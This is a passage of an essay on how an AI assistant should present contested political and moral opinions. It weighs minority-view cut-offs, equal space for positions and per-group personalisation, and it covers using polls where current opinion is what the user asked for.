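A developer could make sure the assistant includes minority views, for example by having it present every position with at least 10% support. In 1996, this rule would have included support for same-sex marriage in any answer about the subject. But a cut-off can exclude positions that are very new or losing support. Ellerton reports that the share of Republicans who found it morally acceptable for transgender people to change their gender marker fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. An assistant with a 10% cut-off would have mentioned that view in 2021 when asked what Republicans think about this, but not in 2026.

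Lowering the cut-off to 1% would admit more new ideas but also many cruel or baseless ones, and no survey can separate them. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer helps because it also admits answers with suggestive evidence behind them, however few people agree. Someone still has to judge the evidence, but an answer with a good argument behind it can then be included before many people accept it.

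Giving every position equal space isn't neutral either. With two positions, m would be 50, and in the illustration an opinion held by 40% would at first rise by 2 points a year and then stall at 60%. The real effect is probably weaker, since an assistant that presents both cases without endorsing either should influence people less than one that takes sides. Equal space also lets people hear arguments they wouldn't hear from their friends.

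If the assistant instead matched each user's own group, Republicans and Democrats would each hear mostly their own party's opinions. Neither party's views would disappear from the assistant, but each would reach fewer people who might be persuaded. Qiu and colleagues similarly think that personalised assistants would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### Using surveys where current opinion is the answer

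The moral objection does not apply when the user wants to know current opinion. If someone asks what Americans think about same-sex marriage, the right answer is that 65% supported legal recognition in May 2026, 6 points lower than three years before. An outdated figure would be an ordinary factual error, and giving the date lets the user spot it. An assistant with web access could look up the latest poll, so it would need a stand-in only for questions that pollsters have not asked recently. A reported majority might still influence some people, but they would know they were hearing other people's opinions.

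Surveys are also a reasonable guide to some choices about the assistant, such as how formal it should be or how long its answers should be. These choices affect current users, and if their tastes change, the developer can change the assistant without having misled anyone.

The percentage of people who support same-sex marriage doesn't determine whether it should be legal. On that question, the assistant can give the arguments and the relevant facts, including public opinion. Many requests fall between asking what people think and asking what is right. An opinion model could help someone writing a speech for a wedding with two grooms anticipate how conservative relatives are likely to feel. If one of those relatives asks the assistant whether to attend, the views of other people their age are much less relevant.
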